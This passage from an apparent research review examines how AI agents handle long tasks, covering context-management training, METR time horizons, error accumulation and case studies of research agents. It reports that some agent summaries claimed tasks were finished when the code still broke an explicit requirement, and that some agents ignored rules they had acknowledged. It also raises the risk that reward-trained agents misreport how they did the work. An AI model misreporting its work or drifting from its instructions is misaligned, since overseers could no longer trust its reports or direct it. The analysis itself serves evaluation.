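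The training method adds three penalties to the final reward. The agent loses reward if its main thread fills more than half the context window, if a branch strays from its subtask, or if a tool call fails. A small model, GPT-5-nano, checks whether a branch has strayed. Each penalty applies to the tokens in the part of the run where the problem occurred, so training doesn't have to rely on the outcome of the whole task to locate the mistake.

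They trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, with a context window of 32,768 tokens and up to ten branches. They tested on SWE-bench Verified and on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions with a fixed collection of documents. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Search: correct | Search: finished within the limit | Search: branches on task | Software: correct | Software: finished within the limit | Software: branches on task |
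|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0 | 80.6 | 77.4 | 49.2 | 78.1 | 47.3 |
| Final reward only | 56.7 | 73.8 | 76.2 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 41.9 |
| Final reward and penalties | 62.0 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 58.0 | 96.2 | 75.4 |

When trained with the final reward alone, the agent solved more tasks but finished fewer of them within the limit and kept fewer of its branches on task. On search, its main thread also grew from about 12,000 tokens to 22,000. The gain in solved tasks must therefore have come from something else, probably better searching and coding. The penalties reversed the decline in context management, but with them the agent solved only eight more of the 150 search questions and eight more of the 500 repairs.

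Sun and colleagues also combined up to 50 search questions into one task. The agent used an average of 32.6 branches on the longest version, although it had never had more than ten in training, and its lead over an agent without branches grew with the number of questions. This is good evidence that the agent's use of branches extends to longer tasks. But the questions were unrelated, so the agent had no decisions to carry from one to the next.

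*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) rewards a summary for leading the agent to act as it would have with its full history. After a compaction, the agent continues from the summary. For each token the agent then writes, the training software compares the probabilities the model assigns with the summary and with the full history. The smaller the total difference, the higher the summary's reward. If a summary of the duplicate project omitted the rule about the test set, the agent would become much more likely to open the test set early, and the summary would earn a lower reward. The same comparison also trains the agent's later actions, moving them towards what the model would do with the full history.

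This addresses credit assignment more directly than a final reward does, but the comparison stops at the next compaction. If the agent needs the removal log two compactions later, only the final reward can teach it to keep the log in the summary. The method also treats the agent's behaviour with its full history as the standard, so it would preserve a mistake the agent makes even when the rule is still in its context.

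Jiang and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a 32,000-token window. On BrowseComp-Plus, success rose from 40.7% to 58.2% with the final reward alone and to 62.8% with RECAP. On SWE-bench Verified, it rose from 45.8% to 46.8% with the final reward alone and to 51.1% with RECAP. Better summaries may not be the main reason for RECAP's advantage. Adding only the reward for summaries to the final reward lowered success to 56.7% on BrowseComp-Plus and raised it to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Adding only the training of later actions gave 60.3% and 47.1%. The larger gain on SWE-bench Verified appeared only when they used both.

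### Training on the reproduction of papers

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model of the same name to reproduce published machine learning papers. The task can take 12 hours and far exceeds the model's context window. A software pipeline collected papers from major conferences and wrote a scoring rubric for each.

Liu and colleagues first trained KLong to imitate thousands of runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They cut each run into overlapping pieces that fit the context window and put the task and the paper at the start of every piece, so the context always included the goal but not all the earlier steps. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, raising the time limit from two hours to four and then six. Another model graded the code against the rubric, and that grade was the reward.

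On PaperBench, the benchmark of 20 papers that AiScientist also attempted, the average score rose at each step:

| Training so far | Score |
|---|---|
| General training | 38.63 |
| Imitation of long runs | 55.92 |
| Reinforcement learning, two-hour limit | 57.29 |
| Four-hour limit | 58.65 |
| Six-hour limit | 62.59 |

Imitation produced 17.3 points of the 24-point improvement. It also increased the average run from 115 turns to 733 and from 1.5 hours to 8.9, so much of the improvement may come from the agent not stopping early. Persistence matters in research, but an agent that works longer can still lose track of its decisions.

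The gains from reinforcement learning carried over only weakly to other tests. On SWE-bench Verified, KLong solved 314 of 500 tasks after reinforcement learning, compared with 304 after imitation alone. On a harder version of Terminal-Bench it solved 8 of 48 instead of 7, and on a set of security tasks 23 of 300 instead of 15. In 22 machine learning competitions it won two medals instead of one, but did worse in some of the others. Liu and colleagues did not test the stages of a reproduction separately, so their results don't establish whether the integration residual shrank.

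### A trained manager for an agent that never changes

An experimenter can rule out an improvement in the agent's own skills by leaving the agent unchanged and training a separate model to manage its context. Yi, Lei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks*, using a manager built on Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model than most of the agents it served. Reinforcement learning updates only the manager, which can rewrite, merge or delete any part of the context before each of the agent's steps.

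The table shows the percentage of correct answers to 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions, averaged over three runs.

| Agent | Alone | With an untrained manager | With a trained manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 27.8 | 21.1 | 36.7 |
| Kimi-K2 | 18.6 | 28.0 | 36.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 32.6 | 21.3 | 35.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.8 | 17.6 | 26.2 |
| Average | 24.2 | 22.0 | 33.6 |

Training never altered the agents, so the gain must come from the contexts that the manager gave them, not from better searching or reasoning. Adding an extra model doesn't explain the gain by itself, since the untrained manager made the average slightly worse. Of the training results so far, this is the best support for the claim that integration can be supplied separately from component skill.

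The manager's notes also look like research state. In many successful runs, it kept a message near the top of the context listing the question's requirements, the conditions still to check, useful evidence, rejected candidates and failed searches. Yi and colleagues had not told it what to record. Kimi-K2 benefited most, probably because 42.6% of its tool calls had been repeats and the notes showed what it had already tried.

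However, the manager can do some of the agent's work as well as carry its results. For example, it can write into the context that a candidate fails one of the conditions, and deciding that is part of answering the question. It also learned from more than the final answer, since it started by imitating edits from GPT-5 and earned extra reward whenever the agent's next search found a document needed for the answer. A manager that could only delete text or copy it word for word would be a stricter test, because it couldn't add conclusions.

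A manager trained with one agent also improved a different agent in 23 of 28 pairings, so it had learned more than how to help that one agent. Transfer worked best between agents of similar ability. The manager for DeepSeek-V3, the weakest agent on its own, kept the context to about 1,900 tokens on average, while the manager for GLM-4.5-Air, the strongest, left about 7,000. GLM-4.5-Air also gained the least, 2.8 points. Stronger agents may need less help, although Yi and colleagues suggest that the manager may be too small to serve such agents well.

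### Practice in reading long texts

Agents can also do better on long tasks after training that involves no long tasks. In *Beyond Reward Engineering*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with reinforcement learning on about 14,000 questions, each with a single text of up to 64,000 tokens. Each question required the model to find one fact among many similar ones, combine evidence from several places, or solve a maths problem whose numbers were scattered through the text. The model used no tools, and no answer depended on the model's earlier work.

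Xu and colleagues gave this training to AgentCPM-Explore, a small model already tuned as an agent. On GAIA, whose questions often require web searches, the share answered correctly in at least one of three attempts rose from 66.1% to 70.9%. On BrowseComp, the source of the BrowseComp-Plus questions, it rose from 27% to 34%. They call the result preliminary, and it covers only one agent on two tests. Still, it offers an explanation for part of what end-to-end training achieves, since a model that reads long texts more accurately will overlook fewer decisions in its own history. Careful reading is one of the component abilities that integration might reduce to.

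### What the training results leave open

Reinforcement learning can clearly teach a model to work across compactions, and frozen agents succeed more often with better context management, even though their skill is unchanged. Neither finding establishes a general ability to keep a research project coherent, because most of the evaluation tasks are search questions or software repairs. A search question has one fixed goal, and a software repair, unlike the duplicate-image project, has tests that expose many errors.

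KLong's task is much closer to research, but its results are the hardest to interpret because better coding, more persistence and better integration would all raise the same score.

Even an agent that always succeeded could misreport how it did the work without losing reward, because the reward in these experiments depends only on its answer or code. Li and colleagues found a related fault in some of the weaker summaries, where a task was marked as finished because its tests had passed, even though the code still broke an explicit requirement. If the grader's tests also miss that requirement, training will reinforce such summaries.

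### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would start with two copies of one model. Researchers would train the first on whole machine learning projects with a final reward, and the second on individual stages of the same projects, with correct inputs and a reward for each stage. Both copies would get the same amount of computation. The researchers would then choose one version of each copy, saved during training, so that the two had equal scores on individual stages. Those scores should be finer than pass or fail, and should include stages with slightly flawed inputs, so that hidden differences in component skill aren't mistaken for differences in integration.

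Both copies would then attempt whole projects of a kind that neither had seen, such as speech recognition after training on images and text, with the same harness and budget. Suppose each copy gets each of six stages right 90% of the time. Component skill then predicts that each will complete 53% of its projects. If the copy trained on whole projects completes 45% and the other copy completes 30%, their residuals in natural logarithms are −0.17 and −0.57. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% level, the researchers would need about 160 projects per copy. If each project took nine hours, as KLong's runs did, they would need more than 2,800 hours of running time, not counting training.

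A third copy should train on equally long sessions of unrelated stages. If it did as well as the copy trained on whole projects, the benefit would come from practice with long sessions rather than learning to connect one stage to the next. The researchers should also compare every final report with the logs and count unreported deviations separately, since a copy could complete more projects but describe them less honestly.

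If the copy trained on whole projects had the smaller residual on unfamiliar kinds of project too, it would have learned a transferable skill that stage scores don't capture. If its advantage appeared only on familiar kinds, it would more likely have learned particular routines, much as Phi-4 Reasoning could combine two factual steps but often failed when AgentCoMa mixed common sense with arithmetic. If the two residuals were the same, and the test included enough projects to detect a difference, training on whole projects would have no advantage over training each stage well.

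## What task time horizons measure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tested more than twenty of them on tasks that take skilled people between one second and 30 hours. It summarizes each model's results as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Time horizons have grown quickly. Whether this growth shows that agents are getting better at carrying goals, decisions and results through long projects depends on why they fail long tasks more often than short ones.

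### From human working times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and had skilled professionals attempt most of them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the professionals' times on successful attempts. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure.

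For each model, they then fitted a curve that gives the probability of success on a task of length t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h / 4^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works, and that when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

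The estimates become uncertain near the top of the range. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence for an upper limit. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

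METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that need judgement. One such task was designing new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

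### More steps or harder steps

One of the original tasks is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script that does it. This takes a person about an hour. Another is to make a trading simulator 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor, which takes eight hours. An agent might fail the second task more often because it has more steps to get right and keep consistent, or because it includes a step the agent can't do at all, such as writing fast code for the processor.

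A task can take a long time because one step is hard or because there are many steps. If one step is hard, a longer time horizon reflects greater component skill. If there are many steps, integration may be involved, but it need not be. Each added step is another chance to fail, so the product of the stage success rates falls even when no information is lost between steps.

### A constant rate of failure

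Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simple model of the first kind. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failing in each minute of a task, where minutes are human working time and any failure is final. If k is the failure rate, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = exp(−kt)

The two horizons follow directly:

0.5 = exp(−k × T₅₀), so T₅₀ = ln 2 / k = 0.693 / k

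0.8 = exp(−k × T₈₀), so T₈₀ = ln 1.25 / k = 0.223 / k

Dividing the second by the first cancels k and leaves T₈₀ / T₅₀ = 0.32. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon for every agent. The 50% horizon is also a half-life, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of all two-day tasks.

Under this model, the seventh hour of a task is no riskier than the first. If agents had more trouble carrying decisions as the decisions accumulated, the failure rate would instead rise during a task. Success would then stay high for longer and fall more sharply, which would raise the ratio. For example, if the failure rate grew in proportion to the time worked, the ratio would be √0.32, or 0.57.

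Ord compared his curve with Kwa and colleagues' by eye and found that it fits the results of six agents about as well, with one fewer parameter. He calls the evidence suggestive. The model fits people's results less well. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would give a success rate of 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, but that is the value after four half-lives, and 12 hours is eight.) People may be better than agents at recovering from mistakes, or the group may have included people of very different ability.

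### Why the ratio cannot decide

On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.09, far below the 0.32 expected under a constant failure rate. With the same 50% horizon, a constant failure rate would give an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, and the model would fail only 6% of 27-minute tasks. The fitted curve has it failing 20% of them.

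Opus 4.5 is an extreme case, but Kwa and colleagues also found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. A failure rate that rises during a task would raise this ratio. The low ratios therefore don't support the idea that agents lose track of a task as it gets longer, though they don't rule it out.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks also lowers the ratio. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate on every task, but its half-life is 18 hours on 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40%. The chance of success at length t, in minutes, is then

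S(t) = 0.6 × 2^(−t/1080) + 0.4 × 2^(−t/30)

The short half-life causes most failures on short tasks, so success drops to 80% at a task length of 28 minutes. At that length the agent fails nearly half of the hard tasks but hardly any of the easy ones, so success falls more slowly as tasks get longer and reaches 50% at 4 hours 46 minutes. Both figures are close to those for Opus 4.5, although the agent's failure rate never changes within a task. Ord's remarks on mixed difficulty imply that any mixture of different constant rates gives a ratio of 80% horizon to 50% horizon below 0.32, the value for a single constant rate.

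| Case | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | Any | About a third as long | 0.32 |
| Failure rate in proportion to time worked | Any | Over half as long | 0.57 |
| Mixture of easy and hard tasks | 286 minutes | 28 minutes | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 figures | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
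| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, March 2026 figures | 55 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.36 |

The ratio is unstable. It differs between the last two rows, from Ord and from *The Ineliminable Anchor*, even though the model and the set of tasks are the same. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which may explain the change. The figures for Opus 4.5 predate that correction. Errors in the human times would also lower the ratio, because putting tasks at the wrong length makes the curve look flatter.

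The shape of the curve is also too common to identify its cause. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, fitted Ord's curve to AI attempts at 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. They measured each problem's length by the times of its five fastest human solvers. When they grouped the problems by length, the curve explained a median of 92% of the variation in success across 22 AI set-ups. Yet many of these problems depend on a single insight that makes the calculation manageable, and long ones take people longer mainly because the insight is harder to find. Solvers have little to carry from step to step, but success still declines with length much as it would if each minute had its own risk of failure.

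### Failures that repeat

Repeated runs of the same task contain information that the curve leaves out. An agent that fails because it makes occasional mistakes should succeed on some runs and fail on others, while an agent that can't do one of the steps should fail every time.

GPT-5's 50% horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, six runs of the same task would all have the same outcome only 3% of the time.

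Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. If success depended only on the model and the length of the task, and each run were independent, a model's runs of the same task should all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. They did so in 83%.

Much of what makes a task hard is specific to the task and not explained by its length. This suggests that agents fail because of particular hard steps rather than an accumulation of random slips. Poor integration could still be the cause, because an agent could overlook the same early requirement in every run. To distinguish a hard step from poor integration, researchers would need to give the agent the step where it fails as a separate task.

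### Difficulty apart from human time

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated how difficult each task is for AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with human time. Their method, which comes from educational testing, gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, chosen to match the pattern of successes and failures. A curve that can bend to fit the data then relates difficulty to human time. On tasks not used in the fitting, their estimates predicted success better than a standard curve on all 12 measures, although several of the differences were within the margin of error.

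A task's difficulty rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A model therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

In the flat range, below 30 minutes, tasks get fifteen times longer but barely harder. If each extra minute added a risk of failure, difficulty should have risen there too. This is evidence against length as the main cause of failure, but only for short tasks, in which an agent has little to carry from one step to the next. Above 30 minutes, length and difficulty rise together. The analysis can't separate them because it gives each task a single difficulty score, which would be the same whether the task had many linked steps or one very hard one.

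Their comparisons also cast doubt on the ratio for Opus 4.5. Curves with the same steepness β for every model predicted held-out results better than METR's separate curves on 11 of the 12 measures. If β is the same for every model, so is the ratio of the two horizons, and the differences in that ratio between models may be mostly noise.

### Lengthening only the execution

To measure the effect of task length alone, an experimenter has to add steps without making each step harder. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) does this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, it gets a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

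The tested models were open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and they had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest did the first step almost perfectly. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, it would have completed about 69 turns without a mistake half the time.

The models looked up numbers and added two numbers almost perfectly when each was the only task. They did somewhat worse at keeping a running total of numbers they were given, and worse still when they had to do everything together. This is a small version of the integration residual, in which a model fails at the whole task despite doing the parts almost perfectly on their own. However, the model here only has to carry a single number, and it never has to judge which earlier decision applies.

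Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, some of them wrong. When the history was entirely correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, as expected from long-context degradation, while much larger models stayed almost perfect. But the more errors the history contained, the more new errors all of these models made, regardless of size. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that the models continue the pattern in the history, including its mistakes.

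Self-conditioning makes recovery from a mistake less likely, but it can't explain the first mistake in a run, because the history has no mistakes in it until then. Recovery matters more in research, where an agent can often correct an early error, than in this test, where one wrong total already counts as failure.

Early errors that persist also appear in more realistic work. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error that caused the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared in the record before the end, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. A success curve would show such a run as a failure on a long task, even though the error occurred near the start.

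Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did much better. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. This may be because they were trained by reinforcement learning, or because the harness removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. Hiding older turns helped the other models too, but a research agent can't just drop its early history, because the analysis may depend on it.

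Reasoning models could also handle far more steps at once. Given all the words in a single turn, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. Without reasoning, models as large as DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

The results show that length alone can cause failure, at least in models that don't reason. They also show that a small improvement in a model can lengthen its horizon. If every step has the same chance of success, raising that chance from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task an agent completes half the time, from 69 steps to 138. Horizons could therefore keep doubling through small gains in component skill, with no change in integration.

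### How much METR's tasks have to carry

METR requires a task to be a coherent unit of work that people couldn't easily split up and do in parallel. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. To do this, an agent has to carry some results forward.

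But METR's tasks are self-contained, so neither the agent nor the human professionals have any earlier decisions to respect. METR compares these professionals to new hires or freelance contractors. On a small set of issues in METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. Much of the human time behind a horizon may therefore go into learning how an unfamiliar system works, and a task could count as long even if it leaves little to remember.

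Kwa and colleagues also rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel, has limited resources or takes place in a changing environment. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks. Most of METR's tasks are cleaner than ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the researchers' own list of differences: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences.

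Each of these conditions removes a difficulty that a research project has to handle. With no other agents, there are no handoffs. When mistakes do little harm, an agent can undo a bad early decision instead of having to work around it. A score based only on the final output won't show whether a report conceals a change of plan.

Lost state also doesn't appear to be the main cause of the failures that Kwa and colleagues examined. Of 32 failed runs by o1, a reasoning model from 2024, the agent gave up too early in 16, reasoned incorrectly in 7 and planned badly or chose the wrong tool in 6. Only 2 were put down to repeating an action that had already failed, the category closest to forgetting what it had done. For GPT-4, it was 12 of 31 failed runs.

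METR's tasks therefore test whether an agent can keep track of its own work within one run, but hardly test whether it can take over a project with a history. A longer horizon is weak evidence that an agent has become better at the latter. Horizons measured on real work might be better evidence. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary from November 2026, reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Difficulty carrying context could explain the slower growth, but so could the fact that real work is messier and harder to grade.

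### Varying length and difficulty separately

To separate the two readings, an experimenter has to build custom tasks. The experimenter could start with a library of small research steps, such as cleaning a table, training a model or computing a statistic, each with an automatic check. The agent would first do each step separately, many times, with correct inputs. The experimenter would then combine the steps into tasks that differ in length, in the difficulty of the hardest step, or in both.

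| Task | Success on each step alone | Expected success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps, all easy | 99% | 96% |
| 32 steps, all easy | 99% | 72% |
| 4 steps, one hard | 99% on three, 75% on one | 73% |
| 32 steps, one hard | 99% on 31, 75% on one | 55% |

If the second and third tasks each took a person four hours, they would count as equivalent when measuring a time horizon. Here we know in advance what causes each task to fail, and any shortfall from the expected success rate comes from combining the steps.

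Like the fly pipeline, each long task would need an unlinked version as a control, with correct inputs supplied for every step. If the agent completed 72% of the unlinked 32-step tasks and 50% of the linked ones, the difference would come from relying on its own earlier results. About 75 tasks in each version would usually be enough to detect a gap of that size. If success fell to 50% in both versions, session length would be the cause. If it stayed at 72% in both, length would matter only because it gives the agent more chances to fail.

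The fourth task tests whether the two causes interact. An agent working on a hard step may forget an earlier decision that it would have remembered during an easy one. If so, the success rate would fall below 55% only in the linked version, and the proportional drop would be larger than on the 32 easy steps.

Task length should be measured by the number of steps a task requires, not the number an agent takes. Wang, Wen and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so long runs would be associated with failure even if length did not cause it. The links between steps should also vary in how many steps they span. A task in which every step uses only the one before it would provide little evidence about long-range links, such as the one from the removal log to the analysis.

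The closest existing experiment, a smaller one by Sinha and colleagues, kept the total number of additions fixed and varied how many the model did per turn. Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns, while Gemma3-12B did worst in the middle of the range. Dividing the same work into more turns therefore affected the two models differently, which a single horizon for each would not have shown.

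## Other explanations of end-to-end failure

An agent that loses nothing between stages can still fail a project. It may choose poor experiments, succeed on one run and fail on the next, or handle long work badly only because it is a weaker model overall. Researchers who compare an agent's performance on whole projects with its performance on separate stages could mistake any of these problems for poor integration, unless they test cases where the explanations predict different results.

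### Research judgement

Research judgement means deciding well on matters that nothing in the project has settled yet, such as whether a failed experiment is reason enough to drop a hypothesis. If projects fail because of poor judgement, we should expect two results that poor integration would not explain. A complete and accurate record should help the agent little, and the agent should also choose badly when it has no earlier work of its own to keep track of, such as when it is shown another team's results and asked what to do next.

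Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. The "Personas" question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The "TabPFN" question was how to detect when data no longer fit the assumptions of a model for tabular data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each for six days in OpenClaw, with $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers.

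The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. They also surveyed the literature and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a clearer rewrite. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own, but scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In the TabPFN run, the agent tried six approaches within 14 hours and rejected them all based on small tests. It then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

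Kirgis and colleagues identify five causes of failure. In the table, "carrying" means the right decision was already in the project, and "judgement" means the agent still had to make it.

| Cause | What the agents did | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging the standard for good research | Relied on hand-picked or synthetic data | Judgement |
| Little creativity after setbacks | Answered criticism with caveats and narrower claims | Judgement |
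| Poor backtracking | Reran experiments but never restarted the project | Mostly judgement |
| Poor awareness of resources | Left more than half the model budget unspent, though they could check it at any time | Mostly judgement |
| Instruction drift | Acknowledged rules about exploration time and later ignored them; exceeded the page limit | Carrying |

Some failures have more than one plausible explanation. The Personas agent planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours, but got positive results from the first after five hours and never tried the others. It may have stopped because the results seemed good enough, or because it lost track of its plan.

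Lost information was probably not the main problem. AI reviewers had already raised many of the human experts' criticisms, including that the agent had hand-picked its test cases, but the agents gave these no more weight than minor complaints. The harness bug erased accumulated context 14 times in the TabPFN run and 5 times in the Personas run, yet both runs failed in similar ways. In another run on the TabPFN question, GPT-5.6 Sol worked in Codex and reread its instructions on every turn, but it still ran experiments too small to support a conclusion and contributed nothing new.

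This evidence covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disagree among themselves about whether the underlying problem is creativity, judgement or getting stuck on an early belief, and they did not test judgement separately. Judgement would count as a component skill if researchers scored it as its own stage. Stage tests usually leave it out, so the integration residual includes failures caused by poor judgement.

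In everyday use, people may supply the judgement that agents lack. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. Task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need, and an automated classifier judged the outcomes.

OpenAI does not describe the interventions. A researcher might have reminded the agent of an earlier decision, which would suggest poor integration, or told it which result to pursue, which would suggest poor judgement. Researchers might also have approved an action or changed the request. The figure also doesn't show how many tasks would have succeeded without help. It would be more informative to know how often a researcher's message repeated something already in the project's files.

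### Inconsistency between runs

An agent may be able to complete every stage and every link between stages, but not reliably. If so, results should vary widely when the agent repeats a whole project, as they would under a constant failure rate. They should also vary widely when it repeats a single stage from the same saved files. Poor integration doesn't have to produce either kind of variation, since it can cause the same failure every time.

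*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) takes five machine learning papers from 2025 and keeps their data, baselines and evaluation code, but removes each paper's proposed method. An agent has to invent a method that beats the baselines. The five tasks have 39 sub-tasks in total, usually different datasets or settings. An agent built on GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. It beat the strongest baseline in 1 of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average.

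In the successful run, the agent worked on explaining predictions from time series. On one of the two main measures, it scored 0.589, above both the baseline (0.448) and the method in the original paper (0.463). On the other, it scored 0.525, below both the baseline (0.573) and the original method (0.602). The reported improvement of 11.5% over the baseline is therefore the average of a 31% gain and an 8% loss.

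Results varied widely between runs. On a task about processing materials-science text, the average score of 13.95 comes from one run that scored 41.85 and two that produced no valid result. But inconsistency can't be the whole explanation, because even the best run scored less than half the baseline's 84.40. On four of the five tasks, the best of three runs did worse than a baseline that the agent had in its folder.

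The agent's ideas varied much less than its scores. In more than 20 runs on continual learning, where a model learns new classes without forgetting old ones, every method the agent proposed followed the same template under a different name. Garikaparthi and colleagues also told the agent the main idea of each withheld method. The agent still fell short of the baselines, so they conclude that carrying out an idea was harder than finding one. This is evidence that poor judgement was not the only cause of failure. However, when given the idea, the agent completed 56.2% of the sub-tasks, about twice the usual share, so having a settled idea may have helped it finish. There was only one such run per task, so the difference could be chance.

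Some failures did involve lost state. Agents kept poor track of parallel experiments, and their summaries dropped important context. Other failures came from poor monitoring. One agent noticed a training log had not changed for hours, decided the output was probably delayed, and kept waiting for a job that had crashed.

Garikaparthi and colleagues compare this unreliability with the "incoherence" that Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured. It is the share of a model's error that comes from differences between attempts (variance) and not from consistently missing the target (bias). If a model's code passes a software test with probability p, the two parts of the error are

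bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

The bias and variance terms add up to 1 − p, the failure rate, where p is the chance of passing. Incoherence is the share of this error that is variance. Suppose two agents each pass half of a set of tests. The first has a 50% chance on every test, so half of its error is variance and its incoherence is 50%. The second always passes the same half and fails the rest, so its incoherence is zero. An agent that forgets the same rule every time would also have zero incoherence, so this measure can miss poor integration completely.

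Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In software repair, even among attempts at the same task, those with more actions than the median had more incoherent errors, although their average scores were similar. Length may not be the cause, because an attempt can take longer when something has already gone wrong. The tested models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, also date from 2025.

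Ordinary inconsistency also lowers success on stages tested separately, so the success rate expected from component skill already includes it. It adds to the residual only if agents become less consistent in long sessions, as these results suggest they do. An experimenter could test whether the project's history or only the session's length is responsible by repeating one stage many times after that history and many times after unrelated text of the same length, giving the agent the same accurate statement of the research state each time.

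### General capability

Models that integrate well may simply be more capable overall. If so, systems with equal general ability should complete the same number of projects, and anything that improves integration should also improve other skills.

Researchers look for distinct abilities with factor analysis, which starts from many models' scores on many benchmarks. In the simplest version, one hidden number per model accounts for whatever the scores have in common:

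standardized score of model i on benchmark j = loadingⱼ × abilityᵢ + remainderᵢⱼ

A benchmark's loading is how strongly its scores depend on the shared ability. If the parts of the scores that this ability doesn't explain are unrelated across benchmarks, one factor is enough. But if models that do better than expected on one long task also do better than expected on others, those tasks may need a factor of their own. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis, which discards any factor no larger than those found in random data.

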